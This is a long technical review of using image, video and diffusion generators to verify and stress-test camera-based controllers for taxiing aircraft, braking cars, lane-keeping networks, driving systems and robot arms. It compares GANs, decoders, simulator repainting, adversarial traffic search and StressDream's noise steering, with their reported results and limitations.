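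The other source of error is rounding after every step, when the method replaces the true set of reachable states with the whole of every cell that set touches. Cai and colleagues reduced this error by unrolling the loop, chaining two or three copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one long network and rounding only at the end. Each copy adds its own latent code to the network's inputs, as well as more layers.

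From a single starting cell in the taxiing problem, the original method gives 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition cuts this to 40, and adding two-step unrolling cuts it to 25. Over a full run, the final region around the centreline shrinks from 661 cells to 240. When Cai and colleagues reran the original method, it took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle, not the 16 that Katz and colleagues reported, and the two-step version took 26. The extra precision raised computing time from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 with two.

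### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues' second test involved a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s. A network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 picture, and a second network turns the estimated distance and the true speed into a braking command 20 times a second. The generator produces the picture from the distance and a code of four numbers.

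They divided the states into 10,000 cells, simulated 5,000 runs from each, and found crashes in 3,463 cells. With one-step analysis, they could not prove any of the other cells safe, even those where the obstacle was 60 m away and the car was barely moving. The cause is rounding. A car at 0.3 m/s stops within three steps and travels less than 3 cm, but each cell is 60 cm long. Once the car crosses a cell's boundary, the method treats it as possibly being at the far end of the next cell and still moving. After enough repetitions, the method can't rule out that the car reaches the obstacle.

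Two-step unrolling proved 384 cells safe and three-step unrolling proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Slower control made the proof easier because the car moves further between roundings. At five commands a second, only 3.5% of cells stayed undecided, but the car crashed in 4.4% more cells.

Akinwande and colleagues have since settled all 3,868 undecided cells by combining the forward analysis with a backward one, which starts from the crash and finds the states that could lead to it. All but one of these cells were safe. The analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of it on these cells. The result is encouraging for testers, because 5,000 random runs per cell had missed only one unsafe cell among the 10,000.

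Most of the crashes have nothing to do with the camera. By Akinwande and colleagues' figures, full braking slows this car by about 7.9 m/s², so it needs more than 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Roughly 3,300 of the unsafe cells contain a start from which even full braking cannot avoid a crash. That leaves only about 150 unsafe cells that can reflect a fault in the controller or its pictures. A search that gave every crash the same score would spend most of its time on starts where a crash is unavoidable.

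Cai and colleagues trained the braking generator on latent codes drawn from a standard normal distribution but verified it only for values within ±0.01. A single value falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four values in a code do so about four times in a billion draws. For each distance, the proof therefore covers something close to a single image. It shows that the controller works in closed loop on that image, but almost nothing about how it performs on varied images. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the problems that will need better methods.

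Simpler controllers are also easier to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared networks for estimating distance from colour images. In ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a large attention-based one of the kind in the original benchmark. The large network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the small one. An engineer who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate controller. A failure search avoids this trade-off because it only has to run the networks.

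### Dropping the latent code

The latent code may not be worth having if the proofs hold only for a small part of the latent space. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue against using one in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. They point out that GAN training rewards variety, whereas a verifier needs the exact picture that belongs to each state. Nobody can say which range of codes to verify, and any range enlarges the set of pictures. They instead train a decoder that turns the state alone into a 96 × 96 grey picture.

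The study tested the approach on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pendulum upright. A revised version adds a braking system. Across the four tasks, the squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than with a conditional GAN, and the computed sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller. With the GAN in the hill-climbing task, the verifier returned the same verdict for every starting cell, so its results did not distinguish good starts from bad.

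Reducing image error did not always reduce the controller's action error by as much. Image error fell by a factor of at least 3.2 on all four systems, but action error fell by as little as a factor of 1.6 on one of them. In the taxiing image, for example, an error of half the brightness range in two centreline pixels gives the same mean squared error as an error of 0.06 of that range in all 128 pixels. The line that the controller steers by may be missing from the first image, while the second is only slightly too dark.

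Geng and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss, which compares what the controller does on the two pictures:

loss = image error + λ × (C(generated image) − C(real image))²

C is the controller, and λ = 0.001 is the weight of the new term. The image error weights dark pixels more heavily because the objects in these tasks are darker than the background.

To see how much the new term helped, they ran each system twice from each random start, once with the true camera and once with the decoder, and recorded the largest gap between the two runs. The table gives the bound that this largest gap should stay below in 95% of cases.

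| System | Conditional GAN | Decoder, image error only | Decoder, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| Car on a hill | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

The control term reduced the gap by 9 to 24%, which is useful, but most of the improvement came from replacing the GAN with a decoder trained to match images directly.

If the control term is weighted too heavily, the decoder could lower its loss by adding faint patterns that push the controller to the right action but look nothing like the camera's picture. The term also ties the generator to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller should retrain the generator too. Akinwande and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting their model to the images alone.

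Geng and colleagues also used the bound to extend their proofs to the true camera, by enlarging the final set of reachable states by that amount. For the car on the hill, the share of good starting cells that they could certify fell only from 96% to 94%. For the pole on a cart, it fell from 85% to 13%, because small differences grow quickly in an unstable system. The guarantee applies to starts drawn at random, so it would not cover a start that an optimiser had picked for being bad.

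### What a search loses without a code

The comparison between the decoder and the GAN is limited because the true camera in the three original exercises is deterministic. Each state has exactly one picture, with no weather, dirt or changing light, so any variety the GAN adds is an error. Geng and colleagues are right to leave out the latent code in such a world, but a runway's appearance varies, and they expect large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds to cause trouble.

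When many images correspond to one state, a decoder trained to match them pixel by pixel produces their average, much as a VAE does. In one state, the camera may see a bright runway dash or the gap between two dashes, depending on how far the aircraft has rolled along the runway. The decoder instead produces a faint grey line that no camera has recorded. The failures Julian and colleagues found happened in such gaps, and with this decoder the controller would never be tested on one. A decoder trained on both day and night images would similarly produce something like dusk and might miss failures that occur in daylight or at night.

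The usual error measures hide this loss. If a perfect generator produces a random image for the right state and the tester compares it with a random photograph from that state, the expected squared error is twice that of the average image, even though the average is useless for finding failures. Akinwande and colleagues report an error of 0.041 per pixel for the small taxiing GAN and 0.032 for their own model of about the same size. They fixed the GAN's latent code at zero instead of choosing the best match for each frame, so a gap of this size does not necessarily mean that the GAN is the worse stand-in for the camera.

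In the braking case, the GAN's poor match is harder to attribute to the choice of latent code, because the proof had already confined the code to a small range around zero. The image at zero is therefore a fair sample of what Cai and colleagues verified. It scored 0.45 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.71 for the new model. It reproduced the scene's overall brightness but not its structure. Some of the difference may come from unfamiliar scenery, since Akinwande and colleagues rendered the test frames themselves and Cai and colleagues never published their training images.

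Without a code, a 30-second taxiing run depends on two numbers, the starting position and heading, instead of the 62 in a search that picks a new code every second. A tester can then try every cell in the grid. But the search can't find failures that depend on driving conditions. If the aircraft taxis safely from every starting point on the average picture, the search will find no failures, even if low sun would cause one.

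Akinwande and colleagues offer a way between the two. Their generator takes the state and a physical quantity, which in the colour braking test is the sun's height above the horizon, from 0° to 90°. They recorded this height with each training image, so the model learned how it changes the picture. With this generator, they proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498; nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. Each failure comes with a description an engineer can act on, such as a sun 12° above the horizon, whereas a GAN gives only a pair of numbers with no physical meaning. If a search finds no failures, the tester also knows exactly which conditions it covered.

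The drawback is that somebody has to think of each condition first and record it with the images. A model that can vary only the sun cannot produce rain or a skid mark. A free latent code can capture variation that nobody labelled. For example, the taxiing generator's code captured how the dashes appear and disappear, although the generator was not given the distance the aircraft had rolled.

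## The case for using the generator only to edit or render images

A driving simulator computes how the car moves, where the road runs and whether the car has hit anything. Its weakness is appearance, because it can show only the weather, light and scenery that its developers have modelled. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, therefore keep the simulator and use a diffusion model only to repaint its pictures. The loop becomes

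next state = f(state, controller(image))

image = edit(render(state), words, z)

where render(state) is the simulator's own picture, the words describe a change such as "make it autumn", and z is the diffusion model's initial noise. The taxiing GAN had to learn where the centreline belongs in each state. An editor starts from a picture in which the road is already in the right place, and only has to leave it there. The verdict comes from the simulator too. If the car leaves the road, its coordinates show it, and nobody has to judge this from a generated picture.

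### Why keep a physics engine

The alternative is a learned simulator, which generates both the images and the motion. Baresi and colleagues object that such models learn from recordings of driving, which contain hardly any crashes. A model trained only on recordings of cars staying on the road cannot simulate one leaving it, which is the kind of failure a tester is looking for. It may also show collisions that would never have happened. A physics engine needs no examples of crashes, because it calculates whether two cars overlap from their positions and sizes.

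The objection is strongest for the last moments before an impact, when the car is somewhere no recording covers. But "cannot" is too strong, at least for video models that have learned from a much wider range of footage. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025) generated videos in which a robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. They reproduced both mistakes on a real robot with props. In another of their videos, however, an object appeared from nowhere, the kind of false physics that Baresi and colleagues worry about.

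A physics engine with poor images also causes false alarms. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) had a steering network drive a research car along 450 m of a residential street in Munich, then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator. The network completed all three runs in the real car, but with CARLA's own images it failed all three simulated runs after about a fifth of the route. They then replaced those images with ones from Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to a recording, and the network completed all three simulated runs. CARLA supplied the motion in both cases, so the difference came from the images.

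Even so, the car in the re-rendered simulation was outside the driving corridor at 67% of the recorded positions, by half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warned more generally that realistic content does not by itself show that a controller will behave as it would on the road. Gaussian splatting also has no latent code. It reproduces one street with the lighting of one recording, so a tester who wants other conditions still needs a generator.

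### Repainting the simulator's images

Baresi and colleagues worked mainly with the Udacity simulator, which offers different times of day plus rain, snow and fog. They compared three ways of adding conditions.

In instruction editing, a diffusion model called InstructPix2Pix edits the simulator's image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". One setting controls how closely the result follows the original image, and another controls how strongly it follows the command. Too much weight on the command changes the shape of the road, while too much on the image prevents almost any change.

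Inpainting uses the simulator's exact record of which pixels show road. Stable Diffusion leaves those pixels unchanged and repaints the rest. This is safe, but the lighting can be inconsistent, with a sunlit road running through a dark forest.

The third method refines the inpainted picture by mixing it half and half with noise, then removing the noise from the whole image, including the road. It uses ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that accepts a line drawing as a second condition. The lines come from the edges in the original simulator picture, so they hold the road roughly in place while its colours adapt to the new surroundings.

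An automatic check then tests whether the edit moved the road. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and edited pictures, and the program scores how well the two shapes agree, from 0 to 1. It discards any edit scoring below 0.9. This removed about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined pictures and under 1% of the inpainted ones.

Baresi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3% for the check, because it wrongly accepted three of the 87 image pairs on which a panel of people agreed. The panel found a changed road in only 23 of those pairs, so the check missed 13% of the bad edits. It also rejected 16 of the 64 good edits, which matters less because the program can make another. The check compares only the shape of the road, so it would accept an image with a lane line painted in the wrong place.

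The diffusion models were still slow, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and they could draw quite different scenery on two consecutive frames. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by distillation, as Katz and colleagues had done for their taxiing generator. For each condition and editing method, they trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, on 2,000 pairs of original and edited pictures. The CycleGAN takes 12.3 milliseconds per image. A test run of 2,000 steps lasted 15.7 minutes without editing, 16 minutes with the CycleGAN and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. Because the same fixed network translates every frame, similar frames produce similar images.

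The CycleGAN repaints the whole image, so it cannot guarantee, as inpainting does, that the road pixels stay unchanged during the run. It also has no latent code, so each condition has only one look, and a tester can switch between conditions but cannot search within one. Video models may remove the need for a separate network for each condition. *RealMaster* (2026) describes one that turns simulator footage into photorealistic video and adds rain or snow on a text command. It works on CARLA scenes although its training footage came from a different engine. For closed-loop testing, such a model would have to produce each frame before the controller's next action.

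### Failures on the repainted roads

To choose conditions, Baresi and colleagues started with 52 descriptions of weather, seasons, times of day and places. They trained a VAE on the controllers' training images and measured how badly it reconstructed pictures of each condition, as an indication of how unfamiliar the condition was. They picked three familiar conditions (sunny, summer, afternoon), three intermediate ones (autumn, desert, winter) and three unfamiliar ones (dust storm, forest, night). Each of the four lane-keeping networks drove in all nine conditions with each of the three editing methods, for a total of 108 runs.

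The cars failed 600 times, hitting something in 81 cases and leaving their lane in the rest. The same four networks failed 31 times in the simulator's own conditions, although part of that gap is probably due to fewer runs.

| Editing method | Edits the check rejected | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 |
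| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 |

Instruction editing accounts for more than two thirds of the failures, and people rated its pictures the least realistic of the three methods. Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations. Unrealistic pictures may mislead a controller that would have coped with the real condition, or the instruction edits may depart further from the training images, as the VAE's errors suggest. The failure counts fit either explanation, but they vary greatly with the choice of method. DAVE-2, a widely used steering network, failed 107 times on instruction edits, 4 times on refined pictures and 7 times in the simulator's built-in weather.

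The edits change only how the road looks. A road edited to look wintry keeps the grip of a dry one, so the test measures only whether the network still recognises the road. Baresi and colleagues excluded conditions such as snow on the road, which would change the correct steering. Inpainting is more limited still because it leaves the road surface unchanged, so it can't add a skid mark, a puddle or a painted strip like the one that led the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

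A smaller experiment used CARLA and InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and a lidar, in ten city scenarios. The editor also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions on unedited images, but on edited ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. Editing lengthened the runs by 20%. Lidar measures shape and distance but not the colour of a lamp, which may be why InterFuser ran red lights more often than it hit vehicles. However, the validity check compares the outlines of traffic lights but not their colours, so someone would have to inspect the images to check whether the CycleGAN had changed the colours of the lamps.

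Further training on the edited images reduced the lane-keeping networks' misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average.

### Editing photographs of a real robot

The images can come from a real robot instead of a simulator. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a Google DeepMind method meant to find which changes to a robot's surroundings would make it fail, without setting up each change in the laboratory.

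The robot arm had to grasp objects on a pink mat. Majumdar and colleagues trained two controllers on more than 3,000 demonstrations, and each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. Both generate movements with a diffusion model, but the hybrid controller can also hand over to a conventional motion planner for the approach. The twelve changes were red, green or blue light, a red, green or blue mat, a black or white bin, a laptop, a candle, a person standing near the table, and a different table height.

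RoboART makes its prediction for each change in four steps:

1. It takes photographs from the start of recorded episodes, and Imagen 3, a text-guided image model, edits them. The instructions are detailed. The one for the bin, for example, says that it must not hide any object on the mat.
2. Gemini Pro 1.5, a vision-language model, compares four edited versions with the original and picks the best, or rejects all four. Majumdar and colleagues gave it a shortened instruction, because with the full one it rejected many acceptable edits. They kept 100 edited images per change.
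3. The controller processes each edited image, and the program reads out its embedding, the vector of numbers by which the controller represents what it sees. The anomaly score is the average distance to the most similar embeddings from training:

 distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two embeddings)

4. The program counts the edited images whose score lies above a threshold, and predicts

 success rate = 1 − share of images above the threshold

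The threshold depends on how often the controller succeeds under ordinary conditions. If the controller succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the value that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 80 of the 100 images with blue light exceeded it, the predicted success rate under blue light would be 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues then set up all twelve changes physically and ran more than 500 trials, with at least 20 for each combination of change and controller. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for the hybrid controller and 0.19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the changes was also close to the real one, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the results are hard to guess. A person near the table made little difference to the hybrid controller's success rate, but moving the table a few centimetres cut it from about 65%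 to about 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly what one would expect from so few trials. That seems generous, because if the true success rate is near one half, an estimate from 20 trials is off by about 0.09 on average. An error of 0.10 is therefore about as good as this experiment could show, and 0.19 is about twice that.

The edits were probably not the main source of error. When Majumdar and colleagues computed the anomaly scores from real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. They had only about 20 real photographs per change, which adds noise, but the result suggests that inferring failure from how unfamiliar an image is to the controller is a weaker step than the editing. The change in table height depended little on the generator anyway, since they simulated it mainly by zooming in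 on the table.

They also used the predictions to decide what new training data to collect. The hybrid controller was predicted to do worst with blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations, some 100 movements, in each condition and trained the controller further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate in those three conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. A fivefold gain from a start near 10% reaches only 50%, but that is a large improvement for three hours of recording.

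Success also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other light and mat colours, for which Majumdar and colleagues had collected no new data, and it improved in ordinary conditions as well. This makes it harder to say how much the targeting helped. They compared the retrained controller only with the original, not with one given three hours of data from randomly chosen conditions. Since the gains spread to colours that were not in the new data, randomly chosen data might have produced a good part of them.

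RoboART does not test the controller in closed loop. It uses only opening images, taken before the arm has moved, and does not measure which movement the controller chooses. It cannot detect a failure that begins when the wrist camera comes close to the candle, or one that builds up over many small errors. It also cannot predict the effect of changes that a camera does not see, such as a heavier object. The edited images have flaws too. Adding coloured light does not change the shadows, and because Imagen edits the overhead and wrist images separately, the same bin can have a different shape in each.

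Choromanski and colleagues, two of whom had worked on RoboART, later started from an edited image in the same way but then used a video model to generate the next eight seconds in response to the robot's movements. They call RoboART's prediction from the first frame a heuristic.

### Searching the traffic and rendering it last

Changing the light or scenery does not move anything in the scene, but the danger to a car in traffic often comes from what another driver does. Two driving test systems therefore search over the movements of another car and use the image generator only to render the camera views once those movements are known.

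Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, start from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second recordings of real traffic. They pick one of the other cars at random and search for a path that will trouble the tested car:

1. A diffusion model trained on recorded driving paths proposes a batch of candidates.
2. A simple model of steering and acceleration turns each candidate into a path that the car could physically follow.
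3. A score rewards paths that come close to the tested car, and penalises leaving the road or hitting anything.
4. The program copies the best paths, adds some noise, lets the diffusion model clean them up, and repeats.

A video model, MagicDriveDiT, draws the view from six cameras only after the search, using a road map and boxes marking each vehicle's position. Rendering every candidate and running a driving model on it would take too much computation, so the search does not use the driving model. Xu and colleagues also discard a scene unless the tested car could get through safely on its recorded path. This avoids the problem Lee and colleagues raised of collisions that no controller could have prevented.

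The study tested four driving models that plan a path from camera images, and measured how often the planned path hit something within one, two and three seconds. The table gives the average of these three rates. The study also rendered the original, harmless scenes with the same video model, as a control.

| Driving model | Collisions, original footage | Collisions, same scenes re-rendered | Collisions, adversarial scenes |
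|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The re-rendered control makes this experiment more convincing than most. Re-rendering alone raised collision rates by 10% to 65%, so the generated images account for some of the collisions. But the adversarial scenes led to 7 to 19 times as many collisions as the re-rendered ones, and the only deliberate difference was the other car's path. Xu and colleagues instead compare the adversarial scenes with the original footage, and report increases of 8.6 to 26.1 times. Scenes chosen because one driving model failed in them often made the other three fail too.

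However, these failures occur in open-loop tests. The tested car stays on its recorded path whatever the driving model plans, so a bad plan does not affect where the car is in the next frame. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows that results from such tests can be misleading. Of the training sets it compared, Challenger-style scenes gave DiffusionDrive the lowest collision rate on Challenger's own test. But in closed loop, the model crashed in 38.8% of runs after this extra training, compared with 37.5% before it.

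Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, do close the loop. Their platform runs each recorded traffic scene twice in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. In the first pass the other cars follow the recording, and the program notes the path that the tested model takes. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other cars, each with a probability p, and the program picks the one with the highest

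score = p × cᵃ × e^(−bJ)

where c is 1 for a collision at the very first step and shrinks the later the collision comes, J measures how jerky the path is, and a and b are weights. In the second pass the other car follows this path while the tested model drives again. The renderer is a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only ten denoising steps. It receives the lane lines and vehicle boxes as they would appear in each camera, plus the previous frame to keep the weather and street the same.

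Over 500 scenes, UniAD completed 87% in ordinary traffic and 40% with the adversarial car, while VAD completed 81% and 41%. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable, because the score rewards early collisions and the platform, unlike Challenger, doesn't check whether the tested car could have avoided them.

The quality of the generated images raises a further doubt. UniAD's object detection score was 18.5 on generated images, compared with 37.9 on real ones, though it recognised the drivable area almost as well. Geng, Du and colleagues conclude from an example that the traffic caused the failures, not the image quality. Both models completed over 80% of ordinary scenes on generated images, which supports this conclusion. But a model that detects other cars poorly can drive well while they keep out of its way and crash when one cuts in, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.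 Image quality may well matter, since *RECAST* (2026) found that the closed-loop results of one unchanged driving model depended on how the simulator drew the other cars.

Renderers are improving quickly. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) evaluates models that generate seven high-definition camera views at once from map data, for 297 frames. For a tester, sharpness matters less than whether the driving model detects the same cars in the generated image as in a real one.

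### Searching over words

Challenger and the corner-case platform do not use the renderer's latent code in the search. Baresi and colleagues vary words instead, as does RoboART. As with the sun height in Akinwande and colleagues' generator, the results are readable, unlike a latent code, but somebody has to name each condition. An engineer can tell from a result such as "fails on a blue mat" what data to collect next, and a developer can use such results to decide where a robot may work.

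Majumdar and colleagues chose their twelve conditions by hand, and Baresi and colleagues took theirs from an industry standard. A list made either way would not have included the painted strip that the taxiing controller mistook for the centreline, or a crossing in the gap between two dashes.

Language models can suggest more edits to test. *LANCE* (2023) uses one to vary the captions of test images, and a diffusion model then edits the images to match. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn driving-test rules into edits, such as adding a pedestrian to see whether the car slows down. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) searches combinations of named conditions, since conditions that are harmless on their own may cause errors together.

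Baresi and colleagues' list allows 7 × 4 × 7 × 9 = 1,764 combinations of one weather, one season, one time of day and one landscape. Each would need its own CycleGAN, which takes about four hours to train on a graphics card, so training alone would take more than 7,000 hours. Words also have no gradient in the ordinary sense, because a tester can't move from "dusk" to "forest" in small steps and see whether the margin shrinks, as they can with a noise vector.

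A text prompt also describes many possible images. If a controller fails on one image of a road at dusk, the cause may be dusk or a particular shadow in that image, and the tester has to generate several images with different noise to tell which. The tester can combine the two kinds of search by using a prompt to fix the condition and searching over the noise for the worst case. Xia and colleagues did this for their robot textures, and StressDream searches the noise of a video model.

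The generated image also does not always match its prompt, so RoboART and Baresi and colleagues both need an automatic check. Such checks make errors too, and a search tends to find them. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) searched for prompts and latent codes that make an image model draw the wrong thing, using a classifier to detect failures. At first, most of the apparent failures were classifier errors. When several classifiers were used together, people confirmed that the image model was at fault in over 80% of cases. Testing twelve hand-picked conditions does little to seek out errors in the check, but an optimiser run over thousands of prompts is likely to collect the bad edits that the check misses.

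Majumdar and colleagues suggest a middle course for future work: the tester would start with a short list of conditions and add others similar to those with the worst predictions. If predictions are bad under blue light, the next round might try violet light or a dimmer blue. This would be a real search with readable results, but it would cover only conditions close to those the tester thought of at the start.

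## The case for steering a video model of the whole scene

An image editor can put a robot under blue light, but it can't show what happens when the robot drops an open bag of coffee beans. A physics engine can show it only if somebody has modelled the bag and the beans, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate this way, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* points out. Some researchers therefore want one video world model to supply both the images and the consequences:

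next images = W(past images, actions, z)

W replaces both the camera g and the dynamics f. The noise z determines whatever the past images and the actions don't, such as how full the bag is or whether the driver ahead brakes. The same past images, actions and noise always give the same video, so a tester can search for noise that leads to a bad outcome.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, argue that a robot should choose the plan whose worst plausible outcome is the least bad:

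choose the actions a that minimise the largest value, over z, of S(W(past images, a, z))

where S is a score for how clearly the video shows a failure. Dropping the bag from a height may go well most of the time, and so may setting it down gently. The difference is that the drop can spill the beans, and the search over z is meant to find that out. Their method, StressDream, carries out this search.

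### Why a few sampled futures look too good

The usual way to judge a plan with a world model is to generate one video and see how it ends. If the model gives a spill a 2% chance, a set of 20 videos will contain no spill about two times in three, and a tester needs about 150 videos to be fairly sure of seeing a spill. Vista, the driving model that Seo and colleagues used, takes one to two minutes per video on an H100 graphics card, so generating 150 videos for one plan would take two and a half to five hours.

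Sampling still gives a fair estimate of the failure rate across many plans, but it looks optimistic when a tester has to approve or reject one plan after seeing a few of its possible futures.

### How StressDream steers the noise

Seo and colleagues tested StressDream on two existing world models. Vista takes the opening view from a car's front camera and four points on the car's planned path, and generates the next 2.5 seconds of driving as 25 frames. Its noise has 921,600 numbers, four for every block of 8 × 8 pixels in every frame. Ctrl-World takes a robot arm's planned joint positions as its actions and generates one second of the arm's work, as five frames from each of three cameras. Its noise has 57,600 numbers. For longer episodes, it continues from the last frame it generated.

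A search this large needs gradients, so the failure score must change smoothly with the video. The tester describes the failure in words, and a vision-language model receives the video with a question such as whether coffee beans have spilled. The program ignores everything except the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

S = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A video scores −2.2 if the model gives "yes" a 10% probability, and +2.2 if it gives "yes" 90%. The gradient of S shows how to change each part of the video to make "yes" more likely. Computing it requires the model's weights, so Seo and colleagues used open models from the Qwen family. The standard versions were unreliable at judging how traffic moves, so for driving the researchers used a version fine-tuned on driving videos, together with X-CLIP, a second video-and-text model. For the robot arm, the model needed all three camera views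 at once because it was much worse at detecting failures from a single view.

The gradient must then get from the video back to the noise, which lies 50 denoising steps earlier. For Vista, that calculation is impractical on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. StressDream skips the denoising steps and uses

gradient with respect to the noise ≈ β × gradient with respect to the video

where β is a constant and "video" means the compressed form in which the model works. The noise and the compressed video have the same shape, so every noise value has a counterpart in the result. The shortcut assumes that a small change to a noise value mainly changes its counterpart, and always by about the same proportion.

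That is a crude assumption, but the score rose steadily when Seo and colleagues used it on Vista. On Ctrl-World, where they could also compute the full gradient, only the shortcut raised the score. An approximation would not normally do better than the full gradient, and they suspect that the full gradient fades over 50 steps or loses accuracy because the denoising runs at low numerical precision.

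Without a constraint, the optimiser would push the noise to values unlike those used in training, distorting the video. StressDream therefore adds a penalty that grows as the noise becomes less like an ordinary random draw in its overall size, the correlations between its values or its spatial patterns.

The program generates a video, scores it and adjusts the noise. It does this 20 times for Vista and 10 for Ctrl-World, then keeps the video with the highest score. A full search on Vista takes about half an hour. Seo and colleagues found that the optimised noise ends up much closer to its starting point than the distance of about 1,360 between two random noise vectors for Vista. They describe the search as local refinement and suggest combining it with several random starts. In longer episodes, the search also fixes the noise for each segment before moving to the next, so it can miss a failure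 that depends on a harmless-looking first second.

### A toy car with known dynamics

A search can easily raise a failure score by generating impossible videos, so Seo and colleagues tested whether StressDream finds only failures that could happen. They used a toy car with exactly known dynamics. The car moves at 1 m/s and turns on command, but at each 0.05 s step it has a 20% chance of turning the opposite way. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 cm. They trained a small world model on pictures from 4,000 random drives, then took 5,000 new starting points, each with a fixed sequence of commands. They simulated each starting point and its commands 10,000 times with the true dynamics, and counted a failure as possible if the car entered the circle in at least one run.

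With the penalty, StressDream flagged most of the drives that could fail and few of the others. Without it, StressDream also reported failures on many drives where the car never actually failed. Classifier guidance, which changes the video during denoising instead of changing the initial noise, also raised many false alarms. Random sampling raised few false alarms but missed many possible failures, even when the worst of ten videos was used.

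The generated pictures showed the same pattern. On a measure of distance from the training pictures, ordinary generation scored 167, StressDream 172, classifier guidance 195 and StressDream without the penalty 697. When Seo and colleagues searched instead for the safest possible drive, the penalty again kept the result within what the car could actually do.

This is the best evidence that steering can find failures that could really happen, though the test conditions were favorable. The noise had only 1,024 numbers per step, a network trained on the true safety margin supplied the score, and the search could use the full gradient. The labels also don't distinguish a drive that fails half the time from one that failed once in 10,000 simulations, so the test shows that the failures StressDream finds can happen, but not how often.

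### Driving scenes and spilled coffee

For driving, Seo and colleagues collected 100 recorded scenes just before an event such as a pedestrian crossing, a car merging or a traffic light changing, and 200 more that ended in a collision. They gave Vista the view from 2.5 seconds before the event, the car's path and a description of the event, then compared StressDream with the best of an equal number of random videos. They used separate models to judge the videos, to avoid rewarding those that merely fooled the scoring model.

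The steered videos matched the descriptions better. On five examples of rare events, 20 rounds of steering also beat the best of 40 random videos. Video quality fell slightly in later rounds, and further without the penalty. In one scene, Seo and colleagues asked for a shrinking gap to the car ahead. With the penalty, the car ahead stayed where it was while the camera car drove on, but without it, distorted vehicle shapes slid backwards down the road.

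The robot tests have a clearer outcome. There were six tasks:

- stacking one block on another
- putting a knife into a light bowl that tips easily
- pulling a knife out from under a spoon
- pouring coffee beans into a bowl
- moving an open bag of coffee beans into a container
- moving an open bag of sticky sweets into a container

Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Ctrl-World on 100 to 250 recordings of each task, including both successes and failures. Then, for each of 100 recorded failures, they gave the model the opening images and the arm's movements, and had people judge whether the generated video showed a failure. Random generation reproduced 54% of the failures and StressDream reproduced 94%, a difference far too large to be chance.

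A method that predicted failure every time would score 100%, so false alarms matter as much as detected failures. StressDream produced failure videos for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily errors, because the robot may have been lucky, and many of the movements did look risky. That is reasonable, but the same argument could be made for any false alarm. Repeating each flagged movement 20 times on the real arm would show whether the robot had been lucky. The best evidence so far that the alarms reflect real risk is that the search made beans spill from an open coffee bag, but could not make them spill from a closed one or make sticky sweets fall out of an open bag.

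### Using the steered videos to choose training data

Seo and colleagues also used the alarms to improve π0.5, one of the two controllers that Xia and colleagues had tested with harmful textures. They had 40 successful demonstrations of each task. For each demonstration, StressDream searched for a future in which the same movements failed. If it found one, they reduced the demonstration's training weight from 1 to 0.1. The weight affected both how often training used a demonstration and how much it counted each time, so a risky demonstration had about a hundredth of the influence of a safe one.

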